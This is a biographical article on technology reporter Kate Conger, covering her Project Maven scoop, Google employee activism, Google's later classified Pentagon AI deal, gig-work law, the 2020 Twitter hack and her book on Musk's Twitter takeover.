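# Kate Conger: technology reporter at TechCrunch, Gizmodo and The New York Times

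## From San Francisco papers to TechCrunch and Gizmodo, to mid-2018

Kate Conger is an American technology reporter in the San Francisco bureau of The New York Times and the co-author, with Ryan Mac, of *Character Limit* (2024), a book about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Two parts of her work matter most to readers who follow artificial intelligence and its governance. In 2018, she and Dell Cameron, a colleague at the technology site Gizmodo, revealed that Google was supplying AI to a Pentagon drone program. After the dispute that followed, Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons. More recently, she has covered Musk's AI company, xAI, and its chatbot, Grok. Companies seldom explain how they decide where their AI is used, and much of what outsiders know about the Google case comes from employees who talked to Conger and a few other reporters.

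Conger started out at two San Francisco papers, SF Weekly and the San Francisco Examiner. From 2016 to 2017 she covered technology policy and cybersecurity for TechCrunch, a news site about start-ups and technology, and in 2017 she moved to Gizmodo. According to her International Journalism Festival biography, she covered cybersecurity and privacy at both sites.

### Voter files and a Google memo

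In one of her early Gizmodo stories on that beat, in June 2017, Conger and Cameron reported that Deep Root Analytics, a data firm working for the Republican National Committee, had left files about more than 198 million Americans on an Amazon cloud server without a password. Chris Vickery, an analyst at the security company UpGuard, found the server on June 12 while searching for badly configured storage, according to the company's own account, *The RNC Files* (2017). He notified federal authorities, and Deep Root closed the server two days later.

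Anyone with the server's address could have downloaded 1.1 terabytes of data, including names, birth dates, home addresses, phone numbers, and guesses at each voter's ethnicity and religion. One file held scores between zero and one for how likely each person was to hold a given view, such as wanting lower taxes. It identified people by number instead of name, but other files on the server matched the numbers to names, so the scores could be linked to individual voters.

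Conger and Cameron reported that Deep Root had confirmed to Gizmodo that the data was its own, and that its founder, Alex Lundry, took "full responsibility". Lundry said the exposure began with a change to security settings on June 1, and the firm did not believe that anyone malicious had gained access. A source with years of experience in campaign data called the records from 2008 and 2012 outdated and not very valuable. That October, the two reporters won the Best Scoop prize listed in SPJ NorCal's *2017 EXCELLENCE IN JOURNALISM AWARD WINNERS* (2017). The award comes from the Northern California chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists, though The Daily Dot's short biography of Conger credits it to the society as a whole.

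Motherboard (2017) broke the story of the Google memo, the ten-page document in which the software engineer James Damore attacked the company's diversity programs, although some accounts of Conger's career say she did. Motherboard reported the memo's existence after Google employees began tweeting about it on Friday, August 4. Its reporters had seen only a screenshot with the title and relied on those tweets and an employee's description for the contents. BuzzFeed News' *An "Anti-Diversity Manifesto" Is Going Viral Inside Google, Employees Say* came next. Conger's story, Gizmodo's *Here’s The Full 10-Page Anti-Diversity Screed Circulating Internally at Google* (2017), followed on Saturday and credited Motherboard.

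The newly published text let readers compare Damore's own words with the account of one of Motherboard's sources, who had described the author as "thinking women are less qualified than men". Damore wrote that average differences between the sexes, partly biological, might help explain why fewer women work in technology, that the two groups overlap significantly, and that you can't infer anything about an individual from averages. He also demanded that Google stop restricting programs to one sex or race. Gizmodo's version left out two charts and several hyperlinks, a real loss because the document relied heavily on claims about research.

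### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Computer-vision software would label what it recognized in the footage, such as cars, buildings and people, and analysts would then review the images it flagged. The Pentagon initially aimed to detect objects in as many as 38 categories. Maven would also let the department track individuals as they came and went from different places.

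Defense officials had talked about Maven at conferences and said openly that they wanted commercial partners, but they had not said that Google was one. On March 6, 2018, Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that it was.

The story came from people inside Google who were not authorized to speak to the press and talked to Gizmodo on condition of anonymity. They said that information about the project had gone out on an internal mailing list the week before and started an argument. Some employees were outraged that Google would help with drone surveillance, while others thought the project raised ethical questions about machine learning that the company ought to face. The reporters also used public records, including minutes of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. Eric Schmidt, who had just stepped down as executive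 chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, chaired the board, and its members had played an "advisory role" on Maven.

Google did not deny the story. A spokesperson said Google was running a pilot in which it provided programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognize objects in footage that was not classified. According to the spokesperson, the software picked out images for people to check and was meant for "non-offensive uses only", and Google was working on "policies and safeguards" for military uses. The Pentagon declined to clarify Google's role or say whether it had other commercial partners, saying the project does not discuss its contractors.

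Google confirmed the partnership to Fortune the same day, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), also published that day, added that the contract ran through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, which hid Google's part from public view. It also reported that, according to the Defense Department, intelligence analysts had already used Maven for drone strikes against the Islamic State. That use made "non-offensive" a strained description of the work the software supported, though it may have been a fair description of the software itself.

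Still, there was a serious case for the contract. People familiar with the program told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms tagged objects and did not select targets or order strikes. A former Google employee told the center that colleagues had heard "drones" and very quickly thought of targeted killing. Google argued that the tool would save lives and spare people tedious work. It also pointed out that anyone, including the Pentagon, could download TensorFlow for free.

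In a radio interview with On the Media, Conger called this last point "a little bit of a red herring". Google had accepted a contract and millions of dollars and had given technical support, so the Defense Department had not just downloaded some software without Google's knowledge. That seems to answer the suggestion that Google was a bystander, but not the separate argument that the Pentagon would get its software whether Google helped or not. As Conger described it, the employees worried most about a later step, at which a computer would decide whether to launch a strike. Maven did not do that, but it did help analysts narrow their attention to potential targets, which is close enough to the decision that the worry had some basis.

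### Petition, resignations, retreat

Objectors inside Google wrote a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The petition had more than 3,000 signatures by April, according to Gray (2018) in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, and nearly 4,000 by mid-May. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of workers from across the industry, started its own petition, which also called on IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work. More than 700 academics also signed a letter against the contract.

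Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended Maven at a staff meeting soon after the news came out, and later hosted debates with speakers for and against it.

In mid-May Conger reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over the contract. She had spoken with several of them, and multiple sources had described an internal document listing their reasons for leaving. Her article, Gizmodo (2018), is the fullest record of their views. Some thought humans, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work, and some thought Google should stay out of military work altogether. Several complained less about drones than about executives who no longer listened. Staff had expected an update on the promised ethics policy within weeks, but it had not come. "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave," one told her. A dozen people is a tiny share of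 Google's workforce, but Conger wrote that these were the first known mass resignations there over a business decision.

Google had told its staff that the contract was worth only about $9 million. Leaked internal emails, first reported by The New York Times, put it at $15 million, with room to grow to $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). In one email that Conger obtained, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, called it "so exciting" that the company was close to winning Maven. In others, according to Live Science's *Google Will End Its 'Evil' Partnership with the US Military*, officials hoped that Maven would lead to far richer deals, including a cloud-computing contract reputedly worth $10 billion. Conger told PBS News Hour that the executives had debated how the public would see the project and talked much less about whether it was right. Employees probably found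 this the most damaging part, since they had been asking for a discussion of the ethics.

On Friday, June 1, Greene told her staff that Google would not seek a new contract when the current one ran out. Conger was the first to report this, citing three people. According to her report, which Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduced in part, Greene said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively.

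This was less than the petition had asked for. Google had signed the contract in September 2017 and would keep working on it until it was due to end in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Accounts differ on what Google promised beyond that date. People who knew of the decision told The Intercept (2018) that Google had not committed to forgoing other military AI contracts. But the petition's organizers told signers that the company "will not pursue similar DoD contracts", according to an email viewed by a reporter for Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Both accounts can be true if "similar" is read narrowly enough.

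Later that month, Google published AI principles in which it promised to keep its AI out of weapons and out of surveillance that breaches international norms, but it left itself free to take other work from the Pentagon.

It is hard to say how much of this the reporting caused. Conger's own articles suggest that word of Maven began to spread inside Google in late February, that employees fought about it on the mailing list, and that only then did some of them talk to Gizmodo. The article was therefore reporting on anger that already existed, although The Intercept wrote in 2019 that the disclosure of the contract "sparked immediate protest". Google also said on March 6 that it was already working on safeguards. That would mean the AI principles began independently of the reporting, though a company might well make such a statement when a reporter has just asked about a drone contract.

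Press coverage spread the dispute over Maven beyond Google. It allowed academics and workers at other companies to join, and some Google employees first learned of Maven from the news. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) attributes the decision to Google's hope of heading off a staff rebellion, which is probably the main cause. But Greene said the backlash had hurt the company, and Google could have waited out a backlash much more easily if it had been confined to a mailing list.

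### The work goes on without Google, and then with it

That July Conger moved to the Times, where she kept covering the organizing at Google, notably in "The Great Google Revolt". Maven also continued. In 2019 The Intercept obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told employees that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work. That company would use Google's ordinary cloud servers for some of the work, but not Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. Walker also wrote that Google was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care.

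The Next Web reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government clients, took over Maven, and that investment in the program since then has totaled $13 billion, compared with a few million dollars for Google's contract. Skeptics of the protest were right that Google's exit would not stop the program or even visibly slow it. But the protesters had mostly asked that Google have no part in it, and for some years they got nearly all of that.

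The pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted until February 2025, when Google removed it from its public principles. On April 27, 2026, the company amended its Pentagon contract to let the military use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reported that the $200 million agreement had until then covered unclassified systems. The news site The Information broke the story a day later. More than 560 employees had just published a letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

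The new terms went well beyond Maven, for which Google had supplied tools in 2018 to label objects in unclassified footage. They let the Pentagon use Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, for "any lawful government purpose" on networks that Google's staff cannot see into. The contract does say that the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the contract as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses.

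Google's defense had also changed since 2018, when it stressed how little it was doing. In 2026, its spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was "proud" to be part of a "broad consortium" supporting national security, as quoted in Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. She repeated that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons without proper human oversight. Even a critic inside Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, acknowledged to Nolan that models like Gemini are currently too large and slow to run on a drone, but he worried about the precedent for more capable systems.

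The broader contract met with a weaker protest partly because Google no longer stood alone. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. After Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google could tell its staff that refusing had consequences nobody had seen in 2018.

The workers' position had also worsened. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, pointed to layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry. She also said that Google had learned from 2018 and had shut down its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists. The Maven argument had begun on an internal mailing list, and the story had reached Conger through it. In 2026, according to the DeepMind critic, many employees did not know that the deal existed. The open letter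 drew about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the Maven petition's total.

Some opponents tried persuasion instead. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposed his own framework, which went unevaluated. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director had quit over the contracts by June. The DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned in October, and Biddle (2026) stressed in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to existing military contracts, not to some future catastrophe. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff, but Google has not changed its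 position on the Pentagon contract.

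## The New York Times, 2018 to early 2022: tech workers, gig work and Twitter's rules

The New York Times hired Conger in July 2018, a month after Google retreated from Project Maven. Her International Journalism Festival biography lists her subjects at the paper as technology policy, Uber and Twitter, but much of her early work there was about technology workers who objected to what their employers were doing.

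In an interview excerpted by Roush in *How a NY Times biz reporter uses Slack and Signal to spot stories*, Conger described how she finds stories. She learns about breaking news from alerts from Twitter and Dataminr, a service that monitors social media. She also spends time in group chats with friends, colleagues and sources on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and Slack, a workplace chat service. If a topic is causing a lot of chatter there, she starts working on a story. Most of these conversations are automatically deleted after a while, so she writes important points on paper, which she said "feels safer to me". This method favors stories about arguments among employees, which were common at Google.

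### A censored search engine for China

In August 2018, The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly building a search engine for China, called Dragonfly internally, that would leave out material the Chinese government censors. Two weeks later, the Times obtained a protest letter signed by about 1,400 employees. The Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Google employees protest secret work on censored search engine for China*, described staff who feared they had worked on the project without knowing it. The employees asked for a place in ethical reviews of products and for published assessments of controversial projects. Some argued that Dragonfly would violate the AI principles Google issued after Maven, which included a promise to respect human rights law.

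Other employees wanted Google to go back to China. They said its departure in 2010 had done little to change Beijing's policy and had kept the company away from the world's largest population of internet users. Charles Mok, a pro-democracy legislator in Hong Kong, replied that a censored Google would let the government say, "Google is OK with it too."

Executives discussed the subject at a staff meeting that Thursday. Conger had a source inside and posted the executives' words on Twitter as they spoke. Her tweets gave outsiders an unusually direct account of how Google's leaders talked to their staff, but Casey Newton wrote in The Verge that they derailed the meeting just as employees seemed to be getting the answers they had been pressing for. Google later retreated, and in December its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that it had no plans to launch a search service in China.

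### The Rubin coverage and the walkout

Conger had a smaller part in the paper's best-known Google story of that year. In the main article, published on October 25, 2018, Daisuke Wakabayashi and Katie Benner reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, a $90 million exit package after an investigation found an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the misconduct and said the article contained "wild exaggerations" about his pay.

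Conger and Wakabayashi wrote the next day's story on the reaction inside the company, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Are Furious Over Report That It Shielded Andy Rubin*. Employees had accused Google of the "protection of powerful abusers" in one of the top questions at a staff meeting. Talking Biz News lists Wakabayashi, Benner and Conger together as finalists for a 2019 Gerald Loeb Award for business journalism, in the beat reporting category, for coverage titled "Google's Andy Rubin Problem".

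A week after the main article, 20,000 Google employees in 50 cities walked out, and Fortune credited the article with prompting the walkout. The organizers' demands, listed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees stage walkout over handling of sexual misconduct by executives*, included an end to forced arbitration, which kept employees from taking harassment and discrimination cases to court. Google eventually gave up forced arbitration. It also stopped taking questions in person at company meetings and required employees to submit them online.

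### "The Great Google Revolt"

In February 2020 Conger and Noam Scheiber, a labor reporter at the Times, published a long magazine article, *The Great Google Revolt*, on how this movement had grown and how Google had turned against it. Portilla (2020), a Spanish summary with the same title, describes the method activists developed after Maven. They searched the company's internal systems for information about a project, collected what they found in a shared document, wrote a protest letter and gathered signatures. In April 2019 Google also dropped an outside AI advisory council it had just appointed, after staff objected to one of its members.

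The method depended on Google leaving most internal documents open to all employees. In May 2019 Kent Walker, the senior vice president, warned employees that the company could discipline or fire them for opening material they were not authorized to see. Many saw this as a new rule, though Google said it had only clarified the wording of an old one.

That summer US Customs and Border Protection announced that it would seek bids for a large cloud-computing contract. Employees petitioned Google not to compete for it. Rebecca Rivers, a software engineer who had signed the petition, looked for existing deals with the agency and found emails about three, all made through other companies: $15,000 for cloud services, $250,000 for a version of the Chrome browser and $600,000 for Google Maps, which she had worked on. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company was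 not involved at the "southern border". Some employees accepted this, but the activists noted that nothing in the contracts kept the agency from using Google's tools there.

Google fired Rivers and three others on November 25, 2019. One was Laurence Berland, an engineer with more than ten years at the company. He suspected colleagues were meeting outside consultants about how to suppress organizing, so he had looked at their calendars, which were open to other employees. Google had in fact been meeting since May with IRI, a consulting firm that specializes in defeating union drives. The other two, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, had helped circulate documents about the border agency.

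A Google spokesman told the Times that the company had fired the four for breaking its data security policies, not for dissent. In a staff memo quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2019), Google accused them of "systematic searches for other employees' materials and work" outside the scope of their jobs. The two sides largely agreed on what the four had done, but disagreed about whether Google, which had told its staff for years to "act like owners", could treat searching its files as misconduct once the searches turned up something embarrassing.

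Walker answered in an internal note, quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly (2020), that Google could not let "internal wrangling" get in the way of its mission. Jennifer Fitzpatrick, another senior vice president, said that consensus on such questions was not possible or even likely and that the company had to make decisions. Managers can reasonably take that position on a contract, but it doesn't explain why they had to fire people who disagreed. If the firings were meant to quiet the staff, they worked badly at first. Attendance at weekly organizing meetings soon doubled or tripled from about a hundred people.

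In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organize, backed part of the workers' case. It accused Google of spying on workers and illegally firing two of them, according to Axios' *U.S. labor board says Google spied on, illegally fired workers* (2020). The two were Berland and Kathryn Spiers, who had made a browser pop-up telling colleagues about their right to organize. Google replied that it supported labor rights but that the two had committed "a serious violation of our policies", according to Engadget's *Labor agency alleges Google illegally fired two workers who tried to organize*. The board later added three workers from the border-agency protest to the case.

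During the trial Google refused to hand over internal documents, some of them about IRI and Project Vivian, a company effort to discourage unionization. The judge ruled against Google, which said it had decided not to use the consultants' ideas. In March 2022 Google settled with six engineers on undisclosed terms, as O'Brien reported in *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*. The judge's account of the documents supports what Scheiber and Conger wrote about the consultants, but the settlement meant the judge never decided whether the firings were legal.

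Some of the activists had concluded that only a union could protect them. In January 2021 Conger (2021) reported in *More than 200 Google employees unionize, culminating years of activism* that they had formed the Alphabet Workers Union after organizing in secret for most of a year. It had about 225 members in a workforce of more than 260,000 employees and contractors, so it couldn't make Google negotiate a contract and would rely on publicity and lobbying instead. Members would pay the union 1 percent of their compensation. Google's director of people operations, Kara Silverstein, said the company would keep "engaging directly with all our employees".

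Conger also reported the views of organizers who had refused to join the union. Amr Gaber, who helped plan the 2018 walkout, said that officials of the Communications Workers of America, the union's parent organization, cared more about "claiming turf" than about workers' needs. The parent union answered that Google's workers had chosen it.

### Drivers, AB5 and Proposition 22

Google's engineers were fighting over how the company used their work, while the dispute at Uber was about whether drivers were employees. Penguin Random House's author page, *Kate Conger*, lists "labor uprisings in the gig economy" among her subjects. The largest of these gig-work disputes took place in California.

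Uber and Lyft treated drivers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance. In 2018 the California Supreme Court made this classification much harder to justify. Under its test, a company can call workers contractors only if it does not control how they work, the work falls outside its usual business, and the workers run their own business. The second condition is the hard one for a ride-hailing company to meet, because driving passengers looks very much like its usual business.

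Legislators wrote the test into state law in September 2019 with Assembly Bill 5 (AB5). Drivers had rallied for the bill outside Uber's headquarters that August. The Loop's *California passes bill to recognize contractors as employees* (2019) quotes a Times report that the law would affect at least one million workers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019), a business lobby, called the court's decision "flawed" and warned that the law would disrupt the gig economy.

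Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies responded with a ballot measure, Proposition 22, to exempt their drivers, and voters approved it in November 2020. The campaign was the most expensive ballot fight in the state's history, according to LAist. Not every driver wanted to be an employee. Joe Renice, an Uber driver in San Francisco, told NPR that he made more than $100,000 a year and had "complete and total freedom and flexibility".

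AB5 would have required companies to pay drivers while they waited for a ride as well as while they drove. Proposition 22 instead guarantees 120 percent of the minimum wage for driving time only, according to 23ABC. A driver who spends more than a sixth of a shift waiting is therefore guaranteed less than the minimum wage for the whole shift. Flexibility did benefit someone like Renice, but the companies also saved money by not paying for waiting time.

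### San Francisco bans facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. Conger, Richard Fausset and Serge Kovaleski covered the ban in *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). The Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 for the ordinance, which also barred city agencies from using results from outside systems. It required agencies to write policies for other surveillance tools, but exempted prosecutors if disclosure might harm their investigations.

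The reporters called the fight "largely theoretical" because the city's police did not use the technology. The airport and ports did, but the ban did not cover them because they were under federal jurisdiction. Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who sponsored the ordinance, acknowledged its symbolic purpose. He said San Francisco had an outsize duty to regulate technology because so many tech companies were based there.

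A revision about half an hour later gave more space to critics. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, said it was "ridiculous to deny the value of this technology" in securing airports and borders. The police officers' union argued that the software already produced useful leads, even if it was not fully accurate. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, preferred requiring the police to get a warrant, and Joel Engardio, of the local group Stop Crime SF, proposed a moratorium until the technology improved.

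Engardio's proposal would address one of the two main objections. Researchers had found that IBM and Microsoft systems identified gender much more reliably for white men than for women or people with darker skin. Matching a face to a name is a different task, but the findings gave good reason to worry about wrongful arrests, and better software might fix that problem. The other objection was that the government could follow people through public places without their knowledge, and more accurate software would make that worse. Castro's warrant rule would do more to address this than a moratorium would, though it would still leave the system in place.

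### The Twitter hack and the Trump ban

On July 15, 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and others and posted promises to double any bitcoin people sent them. Two days later, Conger and Nathaniel Popper published an article in which four people who had taken part described the scheme. The Deccan Herald republished the article.

The hack began as a trade in user names. Some gamers and hackers will pay thousands of dollars for very short ones, such as @y or @6. A hacker calling himself Kirk could seize almost any account by using Twitter's internal tools. He recruited two middlemen, "lol" and "ever so anxious", on the chat service Discord to find buyers, and they sold @y for $1,500. By mid-afternoon on Wednesday Kirk had moved on to the accounts of cryptocurrency companies and then to those of celebrities. The messages stopped shortly after 6 p.m.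 Jinn Xiung (2020) reported in *NYT Report* that, by Twitter's count, the hackers had targeted about 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 and downloaded data from eight.

Popper and Conger matched their sources' social media and cryptocurrency accounts to ones involved in the hack. With help from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, they also found that money from the sale of user names had gone to the same bitcoin address that Kirk used for the later fraud. These checks are good evidence that the sources took part, but weaker evidence for the middlemen's claim that they dropped out before the celebrity attacks, which was the reason the two gave for talking.

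The article also gave a less certain account of how Kirk got in. Kirk had told "lol" that he worked at Twitter, but "lol" came to doubt this because Kirk was so willing to damage the company. One buyer said he had heard from other hackers that Kirk found login details posted in Twitter's internal Slack. People investigating the case said this was consistent with what they had learned. *How did Twitter's hackers do it?* (Hackett, 2020) reports that Twitter blamed "a coordinated social engineering attack", meaning that someone had tricked its employees. Both accounts could be true if a deceived employee gave Kirk access to Slack. They are harder to reconcile with a Motherboard report, described by Forkast, in which a source said the hackers had paid someone inside the company.

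Six months later, on January 8, 2021, Twitter permanently banned President Donald Trump, two days after a pro-Trump mob stormed the Capitol. Earlier that day Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's top lawyer, had told employees at an online meeting that Trump had not broken enough of the rules against glorifying violence to deserve a permanent ban, according to The Washington Post's *Twitter lawyer long weighed safety, free speech. Then Musk called her out* (2022). Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, was working from a private island in French Polynesia when a phone call brought him into the matter, according to the Times's front-page story *How Twitter Coaxed Its Boss On Trump Ban* (2021).

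The company cited two tweets from that morning. Weiss, Grafstein and colleagues (2022) dismissed them as the ostensible reason in *Why Twitter Really Banned Trump*. Gadde's doubts only hours earlier suggest that the rules alone did not decide the ban. The ban made Gadde known on the right as Twitter's "chief censor", although she had resisted calls for it for years. Many researchers who study online harassment told the Post that her policies had made Twitter safer.

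## Musk's purchase of Twitter and the book "Character Limit", 2022 to 2024

When Elon Musk tweeted "I made an offer" on April 14, 2022, Conger was about two weeks into a three-month stint with the Times's White House bureau in Washington, covering cybersecurity and the war in Ukraine. She had gone because Twitter had seemed quiet enough to leave alone. After the offer, she spent half of each day on Ukraine and half on Twitter. That summer she changed her mind almost daily about whether the sale would happen, she recalled in the Lawfare podcast episode *‘How Elon Musk Destroyed Twitter’ with Kate Conger and Ryan Mac* (McBrien, Conger and Mac, 2024).

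Ryan Mac joined Conger toward the end of the reporting on the deal. Conger knew Twitter. Mac had covered Silicon Valley and its rich for Forbes and BuzzFeed News, and at the Times he wrote about corporate accountability and people such as Musk. They soon had more material than the paper could print, so they decided to write a book, Mac said in The Almanac's *Musk's 'Character Limit' explored in new book co-authored by Stanford alum* (2024).

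### The sale and the first weeks

Musk started buying Twitter shares at the beginning of 2022. According to Deborah Friedell in the London Review of Books, the law required him to disclose his stake when it passed 5 percent, but he kept buying without doing so, which the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated saved him about $150 million. He briefly agreed to join the board, quarreled with the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, and offered to buy the whole company for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. He refused to sign the confidentiality agreement that would have let him examine Twitter's finances first. Twitter's side, surprised by its good luck, added terms that would make it very hard for him to back out.

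Musk tried to back out of the deal in July, arguing that Twitter had understated its number of fake accounts. Twitter sued to hold him to the contract, he gave in, and the sale closed on October 27. Robison's *Elon Musk's acquisition of Twitter appears to have closed* (2022) reported it that day. The lawsuit made public the text messages and letters between the parties, which Mac said sometimes allowed him and Conger to describe events hour by hour.

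Musk wanted layoffs immediately. Executives warned him that his plan could violate employment law and breach workers' contracts, and his team replied that he was used to going to court and paying penalties, according to The New York Times' *Inside Elon Musk's Takeover of Twitter*. Two days later he learned how large the penalties might be and postponed the cuts until November. On Friday, November 4, he dismissed about half of the company's 7,500 employees. Some got their first sign the night before, when their email stopped working, according to The New York Times' *Confusion and Frustration Reign as Elon Musk Cuts Half of Twitter’s Staff* (2022). Musk said he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* (2022). Within days his team was asking managers to rehire some of the people it had let go.

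Later that month, Musk emailed the remaining staff with the subject line "A Fork in the Road". Anyone who wanted to stay had to click yes to an "extremely hardcore" Twitter by five o'clock the next day. In Fresh Air's *What Musk's Twitter takeover could tell us about a possible government appointment*, Conger pointed out that the form had no option for leaving, so the human resources staff had to work out who had resigned and whose access to cut off. Friedell put the number who left at more than a thousand, while Mac said it was thousands.

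Musk then called nearly everyone who remained into an hours-long weekend meeting and went through the budget line by line, asking people to justify their spending. He also stopped paying for janitors, and some employees brought toilet paper from home. In December Twitter banned an account that tracked his private jet, then several reporters who had written about the ban, including Mac. Even some of Musk's supporters objected. Conger said Musk went through a period of "deep self-doubt" that winter, during which he said he would find someone else to run the company.

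### How they wrote "Character Limit"

Penguin Press published Conger and Mac's *Character Limit* (2024) on September 17, 2024. The two reporters spoke to current and former employees of Twitter, Tesla and SpaceX, lawyers and bankers from both sides of the deal, and friends of Musk and of Jack Dorsey, Agrawal's predecessor. According to their note on sources, they did more than 150 hours of interviews with nearly 100 people. They also had internal documents, recordings, court records and notes taken at the time. Musk did not respond to their interview requests, according to *How Elon Musk Got Tangled Up in Blue* (Mac and Conger, 2024), the excerpt that the Times ran that August.

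Walter Isaacson, Musk's authorized biographer, was present for much of the takeover, and Conger worried that his book would scoop hers and Mac's, but it ended up helping them. Mac told Semafor (2024) that they treated it "like the voice of Elon", a record of where Musk was and what he was thinking. Conger said Musk was "very unreliable about his own story" and that people around him gave a truer picture. She is probably right about Musk, but the people around him had their own reasons to slant their accounts. Many had lost their jobs, and those who had worked on his failures had an obvious interest in saying they had warned him.

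The book has three acts. The first covers Twitter's long troubles with growth, leadership and content moderation, and Musk's increasing use of the site. The second follows his purchase of the company, and the third covers his management of it.

Conger and Mac say Musk bought Twitter because he loved it and wanted to control what people said about him. In an interview with Darcy (2024), *'Character Limit' authors get candid about Elon Musk*, Conger called him "a true poster" who needed to own the company because a board seat would not give him full control. Mac compared the purchase to a billionaire buying a yacht or sports team.

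"Character Limit" attributes what went wrong at Twitter to how it differed from Musk's other companies. It describes SpaceX as a physics problem and Tesla as a manufacturing problem, but Twitter as "a social and psychological problem." Musk had succeeded at the first two by ignoring people who told him that something was impossible, and he took the same approach to Twitter's advertisers, moderators and users.

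"Character Limit" portrays Twitter as an unhealthy company even before Musk bought it. Conger told Semafor that accounts of a villain ruining a healthy company had bothered her at the time, because they left out the mismanagement that made a takeover possible. She also said that Dorsey, Agrawal and Musk all thought Twitter's way of moderating content wasn't working, though she declined to endorse the right-wing complaint that Twitter had banned too many people.

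Agrawal had been planning to lay off about a quarter of the staff. He was also developing Project Saturn, a system that would show posts to fewer people the more often their author broke the rules, so that Twitter would have to delete fewer posts. Musk had said he wanted nearly the same thing, but he ignored the plan when a few remaining employees showed it to him. Techdirt's *Twitter’s Pre-Musk Plans Mirrored Elon’s Vision* emphasizes the similarity. The reviewer has a stake in the comparison because he sits on the board of Bluesky, a rival that began as a Twitter project, but the book documents the plans.

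### The relaunch of Twitter Blue

Musk's effort to sell Twitter's check mark, which took about two weeks, is the episode that best supports the thesis of "Character Limit". Twitter had introduced the check mark in 2009, after the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued over an account that impersonated him. By 2022 more than 420,000 accounts had one. It was a status symbol, but people also relied on it to tell whether a tornado warning or an election notice was real. Musk saw a class system of "lords & peasants" and decided to sell the badge to anyone through Twitter Blue, a little-used subscription that then cost $4.99 a month. He gave Esther Crawford, a director of product management, ten days to relaunch the subscription, and she understood that she might lose her job if she missed the deadline.

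As a safeguard, her team proposed to Musk on October 31 that accounts Twitter had already verified keep their blue badges and that paying customers get white ones. To show the risk of impersonation, the team mocked up a tweet in which a paid account called @JoeB1den, with a numeral one in place of the "i", announced a nuclear war with Russia. David Sacks, an investor who was helping Musk, objected by email that a white badge "feels like a second-class citizen" and would put off buyers. Musk vetoed the proposal. Buyers would need only a credit card, and no one would check their identity.

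Musk set the price during a discussion among friends. Sacks wanted $20 a month, the investor Jason Calacanis wanted $99 a year, and Isaacson, who was supposed to be observing, argued for a price everyone could afford. After an assistant remarked that many people couldn't afford gas, Musk asked what people paid at Starbucks, settled on $8 and tweeted it before anyone could object.

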